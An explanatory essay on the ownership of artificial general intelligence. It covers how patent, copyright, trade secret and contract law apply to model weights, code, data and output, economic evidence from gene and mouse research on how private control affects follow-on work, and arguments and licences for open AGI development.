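# Who should own artificial general intelligence: private, charitable and open development, and the conflicts for researchers

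## What can be owned in an AGI project, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though contracts and company charters define it differently. Since about 2000, the organisations trying to build such a system have held their work in almost every form the law allows. Some treat it as the private property of a company, and others as the property of a charity. Some license it to a single partner, and others let anyone download it. The choice affects who profits from the system and who can inspect or change it. An AGI project also produces several kinds of thing, which can have different owners and which the law treats very unevenly.

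### The parts of a project and the law on each

A project begins with ideas, such as a new architecture (the overall plan of a model) or a new training method. Engineers turn the ideas into code. The code runs through a large body of training data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. The weights hold what the model has learned. A legal blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, describes a finished model as two files, a simple one that sets out the architecture and a much larger one that contains the weights. Anyone with both files and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The researchers also gain know-how, including a record of what failed. The finished system then produces output, such as text, software or inventions.

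Four legal tools apply to the parts of an AGI project. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited term, even if they arrived at it independently, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright covers a particular expression, such as the text of a program, but not the idea behind it. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it.

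The United States has no statute on the ownership of AI, so lawyers apply these tools to each part separately. The table follows the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), written by lawyers at Sidley Austin.

| Product | Copyright | Patent | Secrecy and contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and architectures | None in the idea, only in a written description | Possible for a specific technical improvement | Good until someone publishes or rediscovers the idea |
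| Code | Good for the text, none for what the code does | Possible for the method behind it | Good while the code stays private |
| Training data | Thin: only an original selection or arrangement | None | The main protection |
| Weights | Unlikely | Unlikely | The main protection |
| Research methods and know-how | None | Possible for some training methods | The main protection |
| Output | None without a human author | None without a human inventor | Terms of use, which are weak |

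Weights are what a rival would most want, but copyright and patent law protect them poorly. Copyright requires a human author, and a training run, not a person, sets the weights. Patents cover things like machines and processes, not bare lists of numbers. As of mid-2026, no American court had squarely recognised copyright in weights. The European Union also has a right that protects investment in databases, but the law firm Dreyfus (2026) concluded that a trained model does not qualify for it and that trade secrecy suits weights best.

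Other people may have claims on what the weights contain. Passages of training text can sometimes be extracted from a model, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats this as evidence that the weights encode those passages in some form. Whether that makes the weights a copy in the legal sense is an open question. The US Copyright Office thinks it does, though the paper points out that the Office has no court case to rely on.

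Developers seldom own much of their training data. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California held that training on books Anthropic had bought was lawful, but that downloading pirated books and keeping them was not. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. Owners therefore have a legal as well as a commercial motive for keeping datasets private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that opacity can help them defend themselves against copyright claims.

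The row on output may turn out to matter most for AGI in particular. US courts have held that an author and an inventor must both be human. The Chambers chapter adds that where an AI system proposes the experiments, chooses the parameters and generates the candidate solutions without human conception, there may be no valid inventor at all. So if the law stays as it is, a system that did most intellectual work unaided would produce a stream of inventions that nobody could patent in the United States. Its owner could still keep them secret, or get to market first. (British law differs on copyright: it deems a computer-generated work to have an author.)

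The remaining option is contract. AI companies attach terms of use to their models and outputs, typically banning customers from using the output to build a competing model. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubted that courts would enforce many of these terms. A licence depends on a right in the thing licensed, and if nobody holds copyright in the weights or the output, it is unclear what there is to license. A contract might still bind the customer, but a competitor that trains on output the customer has posted online never agreed to the terms. When they wrote the paper, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

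### Why secrecy and computing power now count for more than patents

In 2020 patents looked more central than they do now. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, found that the large technology companies were patenting AI techniques aggressively while giving away much of their research. The patents were mostly for defence. A company with a large portfolio can answer any lawsuit with one of its own, and a Google patent lawyer had called the result "mutually assured destruction". Google held more than 50,000 active patents, which could cost tens of millions of dollars to maintain. Giving research away attracted researchers who wanted to publish and brought customers to the companies' paid cloud services.

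Even then, the patents were uncertain. By Calvin and Leung's figures, US examiners initially rejected over 90% of AI-related applications, many of them as "abstract ideas", compared with an overall rejection rate of 48%. The paper described three possible futures. In one, open research continued under the protection of defensive patents, and in another, companies pooled their patents. In the third, one large company started suing, others retaliated, and everyone stopped sharing for fear of giving evidence to a rival's lawyers.

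Developers did become secretive, but the 2026 legal guidance gives reasons other than a patent war. According to Chambers, a trade secret needs no registration or disclosure, lasts as long as the holder keeps it, and can cover things that patents and copyright may not, such as numerical values and the knowledge of what does not work. A patent applicant, by contrast, must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and the patent office has rejected AI claims where the applicant withheld the algorithm. The office became friendlier to AI patents in 2025 but did not relax this duty to disclose. Developers therefore tend to patent selected improvements and keep the rest secret. Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out of their analysis because the information was so hard to get, so they could not measure how far this had already gone in 2020.

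Secrecy can fail all at once. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, notes that a competitor with stolen weights could reuse or adapt them at almost no extra cost. Trade secret law also doesn't stop a rival who works out the same thing independently, or who buys a product and takes it apart. It is unclear whether the second exception covers distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* sets out both readings. On one, a competitor who pays for access and studies the answers is doing ordinary reverse engineering, which is lawful. On the other, distillation goes beyond a finished product and takes the learned capability itself, which cost the developer billions of dollars in computing.

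Computing power is different because a company can own chips and data centres as physical property, and a contract to rent them does not depend on whether a training run counts as authorship. A rival with every right to use a published method may still lack the computing power to build the system. Henderson and Lemley even said it is not obvious what generative AI companies sell beyond access to the computing that produces the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

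### Who the owner can be

Patent rights start with the inventor, but employment agreements usually assign them to the employer. In practice, the owner is therefore an organisation, and the kind of organisation matters.

An ordinary company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and share in the profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its founding certificate names a public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Directors have a lot of room, because an informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce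 the duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate trust and several classes of shares make it harder to say who controls the company.

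A charity has no shareholders. It may charge for its work, pay salaries and run a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. A charity can also own shares in a company, which makes the distinction between charitable and private ownership less clear. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes how OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a hybrid that capped its investors' profits, and then to a public benefit corporation.

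A state body, such as a national laboratory, can own a project outright. Governments also have some power over inventions they do not own. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 court decision under which the US government may use a patented invention without permission, and the patent holder can only claim payment at market rates. The government can also forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application that bears on national security. In 2018 such secrecy orders covered 5,792 applications.

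Finally, work can have no owner. Anyone can use work in the public domain, because the rights to it have expired or never existed. Under US copyright law, anything an AI system writes entirely by itself is in the public domain from the start.

A licence is permission to use something that another party owns. Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises to give that permission to nobody else. The owner keeps the title but may have sold most of its value. Because it is doubtful that copyright covers model weights, an exclusive licence to them amounts in practice to a contract plus access to the files.

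### Who owns the design, and who may see it

Who owns a technology and who can see how it works are separate questions, though people often confuse them. With a patent, one party owns the invention, but anyone can read how it works. AI companies have long made a similar split by publishing their methods while keeping the model weights private. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) cites as examples Google's publication of the full architecture of its PaLM language model and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Access also varies in degree. A company may let only a few of its own staff access the weights, and according to an article on Mondaq, new safety rules may require companies to disclose information they would rather protect as trade secrets.

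Open source software has code that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. People disagree about how much else a developer must release for an AI system to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, approved one for AI in October 2024. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, a developer must release the weights, the code for training the system and building the dataset, and either the training data or enough detail to reproduce it.

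Open weights is a looser term, meaning that anyone may download the weights, usually without the data or the full method. Meta's Llama models have open weights but fail the stricter test, Gizmodo explained, because Meta restricted some commercial uses and did not fully disclose the training data. Such restrictions on use are common. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns businesses of limits on the volume of use and bans on training a competing model. Other developers restrict use much less. Alibaba releases its Qwen models mostly under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

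Whether an owner is charitable or commercial therefore does not settle whether its work is open or closed. All four combinations have existed.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Charitable** | The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo language model in 2024 with weights, code and training data | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most new research private by default |
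| **Commercial** | Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly under Apache 2.0 | Google's PaLM, whose weights Google never released |

These categories fit some projects only roughly. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so only its weights are open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute withheld research results rather than a large model, which it did not have.

### Timeline, 2000 to December 2026

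- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that later becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **2008:** Ben Goertzel and colleagues release OpenCog, an open source AGI project that draws on code from Goertzel's company Novamente.
- **2010:** DeepMind starts as a private company in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- **2015:** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit.
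- **2019:** OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company, and Microsoft invests in it.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2023:** Meta releases the weights of Llama 2 for download.
- **2024:** The Open Source Initiative approves its definition of open source AI.
- **2025:** OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a PBC, in which the nonprofit holds shares.
- **2026:** Anthropic files confidentially to go public, a move that Fortune (2026) read as an attempt to beat OpenAI to the stock market. Its shares begin trading on November 19, in what Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) called the biggest public stock offering ever.

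## The case for private ownership

People who want AGI to be private property usually make four arguments. First, knowledge is easy to copy, so investors will put too little into it unless someone can own the result. Second, developing the most capable AI systems costs more than donors give. Third, shares in the company attract and keep good researchers. Fourth, an owner can hold back a dangerous design. One could accept the argument about money and still doubt the one about copying. The best evidence is on the copying argument and comes from research on genes and laboratory mice.

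### Knowledge is cheap to copy

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and concluded that a competitive market would not produce enough of it. A firm can pass on a better method at almost no cost, but so can anyone who buys it, and once the first customer starts reselling, the firm has little left to sell. Customers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A laboratory trying to sell an unpublished training method would face both problems.

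Research is also risky, and nobody will insure it properly, because an inventor with insurance against failure has less reason to try to succeed. A large company with many projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow thought this was an imperfect solution.

Property rights give investors a reason to pay for research, because a patent or a well-kept secret lets the inventor charge for the information. The protection is only partial, since using a discovery tends to reveal it, employees take what they know to new jobs, and the law cannot draw a sharp line around an idea. Property rights encourage basic research least, because its results are useful mainly for further research, whose value is hard to guess.

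Arrow was equally clear about the drawback of ownership. Since sharing existing information costs almost nothing, the ideal price for it is zero, and any higher price excludes people who could have used it. The owner's profit therefore depends on limiting the discovery's use to less than the ideal.

The argument also does not favour a monopoly over the whole industry. In an invented example, buyers want 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from $80 to $40.

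- **An inventor who licenses competing producers** charges a royalty of $30 a unit. The price falls from $80 to $70, buyers take 30 units, and the inventor earns $900.
- **A monopolist safe from new entrants** was already earning $100, by selling 10 units at $90. With the invention it earns $900, so it gains only $800.

In general, if a monopolist would earn P before a large invention and P′ after it, the outside inventor's incentive is P′ and the monopolist's is P′ − P. Arrow showed that the monopolist's incentive is also lower for small inventions. Even the outside inventor does not capture the invention's full value, because buyers in the example gain another $250 from the lower price. Arrow tentatively took this as a sign that markets are biased against major inventions, and AGI would presumably be a very major one.

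Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, should pay for research, a point that defenders of private ownership tend to leave out. He saw no need for the firm to be the basic unit of invention, and suggested contracts with individuals and institutes funded by industry, government or philanthropy. He conceded that such funders would struggle to decide how much to spend and to keep the researchers efficient. His paper gives a good reason to think that an unaided market underinvests in research, but it doesn't establish that private property is the best remedy.

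### More money than donors give

OpenAI gave the best-known version of the funding argument in March 2019, when it set up its capped-profit company. It expected to need billions of dollars over the following years for computing power and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while serving its mission. Unlike a charity, the new company could promise investors a share of its profits.

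A few billion dollars now looks modest for developing AGI. By Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the company had raised $141 billion and had computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion or so before fees. Donors seem unlikely to give on this scale to a project that might fail.

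Shares suit such a project because they spread the risk. Each investor can buy a small stake and hold stakes in many other ventures, so each loses little from a failure that would ruin a single backer. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch estimated that developing a new military aircraft or missile would cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and he thought it obvious that no aircraft company could take the risk. Investors have now put far more than that into one AI company, even after adjusting for inflation.

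I would not take the figures to show that every dollar has to come from shareholders, however.

Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the computing commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so the company is relying on growth and will need customers to supply much of the money. A charity can also have customers, but it cannot sell shares to fund itself until the revenue arrives.

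The argument about money is therefore strongest against a charity that relies on donations, and weaker against a government, which can raise comparable sums through taxes and borrowing. It also doesn't show that a company must keep its designs secret, since Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and still operates as a business.

### Shares as pay

OpenAI's 2019 announcement also gave recruitment as a reason for the new structure, because the company could now offer employees start-up-style equity. A charity cannot do this because of the non-distribution constraint. Shares earned over several years also give employees a reason to stay, which matters to an owner whose main protection is secrecy, since researchers who leave take their know-how with them.

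Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to pay more. In the model in *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), a university lets scientists choose their own approach, while a company can order them to take the most practical one. Scientists dislike such orders when they would have chosen differently, so the company must offer a higher wage to compensate. On this account, part of a researcher's equity is payment for letting the company decide what they work on.

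It is less clear how much shares matter to researchers compared with other attractions. Arrow stressed that prestige and other rewards besides money had long supported basic research, and a laboratory with more computing power may attract people whatever it pays. Shares may also affect researchers' judgement about the risks of their own work.

### Holding back a dangerous design

Ownership is a right to exclude others. When a design is dangerous, exclusion may be the main benefit of private ownership, even though the economic argument counts it as a drawback because it keeps useful knowledge from people who could use it. An owner who keeps the weights private can offer the model only over a network, watch for misuse and withdraw access, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

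Even Ben Goertzel, a prominent advocate of open development, accepted in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that leaving a particular AGI system with a chosen group might be safer than spreading knowledge of it widely. He thought this depended on how well-meaning the group was, how many capable but malicious or careless people there were, how much computing power the system needed, and whether outsiders would start a fight over being shut out. He also doubted that large companies could keep a complicated design secret for years, because their employees leave so often.

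A company that can withhold a product may still lack a motive to do so, because it would lose sales and perhaps its lead. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but would adopt the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal only if the whole industry did. A company in that position might keep a powerful model off the market and still use it heavily inside its own laboratory.

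A charity can also withhold a design, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did with its research from 2018. The argument about danger therefore supports closed development, and favors private ownership over free release but not over charitable ownership.

### What happened to genes under private control

The claim that ownership encourages investment is hard to test, because nobody can observe the inventions that investors declined to fund. Economists have had more success measuring how much later research is lost when someone owns an earlier discovery.

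*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, a working paper; final version 2013) draws its evidence from the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft, which put them all in the public domain. In the meantime, Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the 27,882 in the study.

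Celera controlled its data mainly by contract. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish the results. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, even though it was publicly known that the same data would be free by 2003.

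Williams first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, against 2.1 for the others, and 3.0% featured in a diagnostic test, against 5.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Celera because the public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical value, so Celera's were less promising from the start. Adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001 cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.33 publications per gene.

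She then ran two tests that avoid most of this problem. One followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose when Celera's control ended. The other looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the timing was close to random. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but scientists still knew less about what the genes in the 2003 group did. The data are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of control and never making it up. Across her tests, Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

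Williams suggests that difficulties in bargaining kept some potential users from buying a licence. A company usually negotiated after it had spent money on a product, when it was in a weak position to refuse Celera's price. It also had to reveal its idea to Celera, which developed products of its own. Academics were uncertain about the terms, and one scientist did not know whether they allowed her to share the data with her graduate students.

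Some scientists may simply have moved to other genes, which would make the total loss smaller. Celera may also have sped up sequencing overall. After the company entered the race, the public project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003, which many observers credited to the competition. If the hope of owning genes drew Celera in, ownership could have done more good than harm overall. Williams did not try to settle whether it did, but she pointed out that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release the data, which would have kept the reward without the restrictions.

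### Why gene patents had a different effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, returned to human genes and got a different answer, with two methods suggesting that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. One method therefore compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones. The other used differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

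The results are compatible because the two kinds of right restrict different things. A patent application discloses the gene's sequence, and the patent office generally publishes applications whether or not it later grants them. Researchers could read about the gene and study it in either case without obtaining anything from the patent holder, so comparing the two cases isolates the effect of the legal right to exclude. Celera's customers needed the data itself and had to accept a contract before they could see it. The most likely lesson is that control over access harms later research more than a legal title alone does.

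### What happened when mice became easier to get

The study by Murray and colleagues fits this explanation, although it concerned patented property. The chemical company DuPont held rights to two methods of engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted these mice needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year, and DuPont claimed rights over what they later developed. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not affect mice made by other methods, so those mice could serve as a comparison group.

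*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, reports a sample of 2,171 mice, each linked to the article that first described it. Only about a tenth were Cre-lox or Onco mice. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite its original article, so citations before and after the agreements show how much research used each mouse. According to Williams, an early draft put the increase for the affected mice at 20% to 40%, close to her own figure for genes.

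Most of the new citations came from researchers and institutions that had not used the mouse before. The citing papers also used subject keywords that had never appeared with that mouse, which Murray and colleagues took as a sign of new lines of research. A laboratory with an established project would pay DuPont's price, but one with an odd idea that might fail often would not.

If weaker ownership discourages invention, scientists should have created fewer Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements, but the American Economic Association reports no apparent decline. This is only modest evidence against the incentive argument, because DuPont had already invented the methods, many of the people making new mice were academics with other reasons to do so, and NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* left DuPont able to profit from commercial uses.

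The terms of access in each case can be set beside those for a privately held AI model.

| | What outsiders can see | What users must accept | When control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | The data, after accepting terms | No redistribution, and a licence for commercial use | By 2003, when the public project caught up |
| Patented genes | The sequence, in a public document | A licence for uses the patent covers | When the patent expires |
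| DuPont's mice before the agreements | The published method, but not the mouse without permission | A licence, annual reports and claims on later products | For academics, with the agreements of 1998 and 1999 |
| A closed AI model | Its answers, but not its weights | Terms of use, often with a ban on training rivals | No fixed date |

AI trade secrets are much more like Celera's database than like gene patents. In both cases the owner controls access and sets conditions by contract. AI secrecy has no scheduled end and is stricter, since academics could at least examine Celera's data. This suggests that it substantially hinders outside research, but the 20% to 30% figure is for genes, and there is no good reason to apply it to AI.

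### Whether commercial goals narrow the research

Goertzel objects that ownership also affects the owner's research. Even a well-intentioned company has specific commercial goals, and he argues that these bias its researchers, who then overlook promising directions and certain risks. Arrow offers some support. Early in a line of research nobody knows which approach will work, so it helps to try many and share the results among them, but competing owners are reluctant to share.

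The reply is that projects sometimes need focus. In the model that Murray and colleagues use, research passes through several stages before it yields a product. A company's scientists always work on the practical approach, while academics do so only when they prefer it. The company therefore succeeds more often, but pays higher wages. It does better than academia only when pV is greater than z, where p is the chance of success at a stage, V is the value of succeeding and z is the extra pay a scientist needs to accept unwelcome work.

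A made-up example shows why the stage matters. The finished product is worth 30, the chance of success is one half, and z is 10. Academics prefer the practical approach half the time. They earn a wage of 1, while a company has to pay 6.

- **At the last stage**, the company expects 0.5 × 30 − 6 = 9. The university expects 0.25 × 30 − 1 = 6.5.
- **At the stage before**, success is worth only 9, the value of starting the last stage. The company now expects 0.5 × 9 − 6 = −1.5, and the university 0.25 × 9 − 1 = 1.25.

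Academic freedom therefore suits early research, while private direction suits later stages. Whether the objection succeeds against private AGI depends on how far the research has progressed. Commercial focus is an advantage if the remaining task is mostly to enlarge and refine methods that already work, but it could be a disadvantage if AGI needs new ideas. The model leaves out Goertzel's other worry, that commercial researchers will miss risks, because it measures success only by the value of the product.

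### Where computing power changes the comparison

A laboratory that gained access to a gene sequence or a mouse could usually start work at modest cost. Williams cites an estimate that turning a genetic finding into a validated diagnostic test may take only weeks or months. Few laboratories can afford to train a frontier model, so publishing the method for training one might produce much less new work than opening access to the mice did, or benefit only a few rich competitors. Releasing a trained model's weights is more like opening access to the mice, because running or adapting a model costs far less than training it.

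Computing power also limits how far Arrow's argument applies. He thought the ideal price of information was zero because any number of people can use an idea at once. Chips cannot be shared this way, so charging for computing is no more wasteful than charging for electricity. His argument still applies to the cost of training, since a rival who obtains the weights benefits from the training without paying for it. It applies much less to the cost of answering each customer, which the rival also has to pay.

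The gene and mouse studies also begin after someone has made the discovery. The public project was going to sequence Celera's genes anyway, and DuPont's methods already existed. The studies can therefore estimate how much restrictions hinder later researchers, but they cannot show whether investors would commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing if they expected to own none of the results.

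Williams and Murray et al. could treat more research as a good result because another paper on a gene or a mouse is rarely dangerous. Follow-on work with a capable AI model could include removing its safeguards or using it to design a weapon, and counting papers or products would not distinguish useful work from harmful work.

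## The case for releasing designs freely

Advocates of releasing AGI designs freely worry more about the people who will have to live with an AGI, whereas the arguments for private ownership are mostly about getting one built. These advocates argue that the public cannot trust designers whose work it cannot see, and that outsiders will find mistakes the designers missed. Many of their arguments date from 2008 to 2016, when open AGI projects were small programs that a volunteer could read and run, and some remain more convincing than others.

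### Designers as humanity's agents

Bill Hibbard's argument in *Open Source AI* (2008) starts from people's reliance on experts to act for them, as voters rely on legislators and shareholders on executives. These agents may be tempted to serve their own interests instead, which Hibbard called corruption. The main protection is transparency, meaning that the people represented can find out what their agents are doing.

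Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the designers of a superhuman AI and the managers who control the money act for all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone. The law doesn't recognise this, so they may feel no duty to the public, and even those who do would face intense temptation. He wanted the law to treat them as humanity's agents, and thought that transparency would then require an open source design. He also expected openness to make the politics more cooperative by reassuring people that they and experts they trust had a part in the decision.

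Hibbard's argument is weakest where it moves from transparency to open source. Shareholders can demand audited accounts without gaining the right to copy the company's products, and a government could inspect an AGI design in confidence. Hibbard's premises support disclosing the design to someone who answers to the public. To justify releasing it to everyone, he would need to add that confidential inspectors are also agents whom the public cannot check.

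Hibbard did answer the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. He argued that an elite that controls such weapons has good reasons not to use them, because using them destroys wealth and undermines the elite's legitimacy. Using AI selfishly, however, would increase an elite's power without destroying anything it needs, and the elite could use the AI to stop others from building their own. Hibbard accepted that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people, but he relied on well-meaning developers to stay ahead of them with the support of democratic governments. He thought these governments controlled far more technology than any other institution, which looks doubtful given Anthropic's computing commitments.

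### More readers find more errors

Publication can help honest designers too. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a design that would provably stay friendly to humans as it improved itself. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would last. Hibbard thought this reply failed because a machine has to implement its intentions in physical hardware, so a proof about intentions needs a proof about the physical world.

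Hibbard concluded that if there can be no guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Openness would help even if a proof were possible, since published proofs get more scrutiny and outsiders could check that the program meets the proof's conditions. His evidence, which he admitted was anecdotal, was his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he released as open source in 1989. The problems he had feared never arose, and users were surprisingly generous with help.

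The argument works better for some kinds of AI than for others. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, line by line. Outsiders who have the weights can still run experiments that the owner would not allow over a network, though this is slower and less certain than spotting a bug in code. The Thousand Brains Project develops Monty, an open source system inspired by the brain. Its *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* argues that people can easily see how Monty reaches its conclusions, unlike with deep learning systems. It also says that Monty is still far from having dangerous abilities, so Monty does not yet prove that a powerful system can be this easy to inspect.

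### Can a closed group keep its promises?

Goertzel and Pitt both worked on OpenCog, the open source AGI project. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they were less sure of their case than Hibbard was of his. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, however good its members were. Such a group might also lose control of its design if its leadership were subverted, outsiders used force, or a member defected for money or power.

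Terrorists might, however, copy an open project and build something destructive. Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorists make little use of dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because few have the skill to turn it into working technology. (An AGI that could do the engineering itself would weaken this protection.) They said that nobody could weigh these factors rigorously and that neither approach was a panacea. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) described their paper as more decisive, writing that it had found that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

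The paper's nine proposals aim to make an AGI more likely to treat people well. Goertzel and Pitt say that some of them assume an open project, without listing which. A closed laboratory could clearly adopt several, such as giving the system stable goals or teaching it ethics in stages. Four depend more on outsiders:

- The early stages of self-improvement should go slowly, with people closely involved.
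- The AGI should have close links to the "Global Brain", meaning the whole network of people, computers and online information, so that it learns ethics from many people.
- People with opposed views should work out shared values for the AGI through long discussions, like some that helped South Africa to end apartheid peacefully.
- There should be a community of AGIs of roughly equal power, which could correct a member that went astray.

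Even these do not all require a free design. A closed company with a popular product hears from many people, and it could hold a public consultation on values. It would have more trouble convincing outsiders that its system had the values the public had agreed on. The community of AGIs benefits most directly from free release, because many owners could then run comparable systems. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the systems to be able to inspect each other's contents. They conceded that the community would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest.

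In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel added that an open project would probably produce a better system. He compared building AGI to building the core of an operating system, difficult technical work that open source developers have done well with Linux. A small, talented group could always copy the open code and perfect its own version. He conceded that secrecy makes more sense if AGI depends on one simple trick, and less if it emerges from many components over several years.

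### Open code is not enough

By 2021 Goertzel thought events had exposed a gap in the argument. Modern AI systems get their abilities from code combined with large amounts of data. If a live system learns from private data and runs where outsiders cannot examine it, its owner keeps control even if anyone can read the code. His answer was SingularityNET, an organisation he founded in 2017 to run AI across a network of computers with many owners. He admitted this is much harder than publishing code. For example, the system's memory has to be searchable across machines that belong to different people.

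The cost of computing also limits what people can do with open code. The Thousand Brains Project tries to avoid both problems. It publishes its training data as well as its code, and its developers say that Monty does not need prohibitive amounts of computing.

A critic on the Thousand Brains Project's forum replied that the rich would benefit most anyway, because Monty is meant for robots. The critic argued that anyone can rent a powerful server by the hour, but most people have no access to production lines and supply chains. Viviane Clay, answering for the project, agreed that many future uses would need robots that not everyone can get. But she still thought openness was safest, because somebody will eventually build the technology and no single well-meaning group could keep control of it.

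### Permissive and copyleft licences

An owner who wants to keep a design open can choose between two main kinds of licence. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, lets people do almost anything with the code, including selling a modified version and keeping the changes secret. A copyleft licence also lets anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a modified version must release it on the same terms. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which Encyclopedia.pub lists as OpenCog's licence, extends this duty to anyone who offers a modified version as an online service. Copyleft stops companies from keeping their improvements to a free design private, but it puts off more companies than a permissive licence does.

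Numenta, a company founded by Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, originally released software based on its theory of the neocortex under the AGPL. Numenta's *A Word on Licensing* explains that this kept new work open to the community and earned money, because businesses that wanted to keep their own code private could buy an exception. Numenta stopped selling exceptions when the software was years old and the company no longer maintained it. It later moved the code to the MIT licence to give the community more freedom.

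Copyleft may not work for model weights, because it relies on copyright, which weights probably lack in the United States. A company could then take weights released under copyleft, improve them and keep the result private. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* takes no position on whether a licence can control weights after their release. A lack of copyright would matter less for permissive licences, which impose few conditions.

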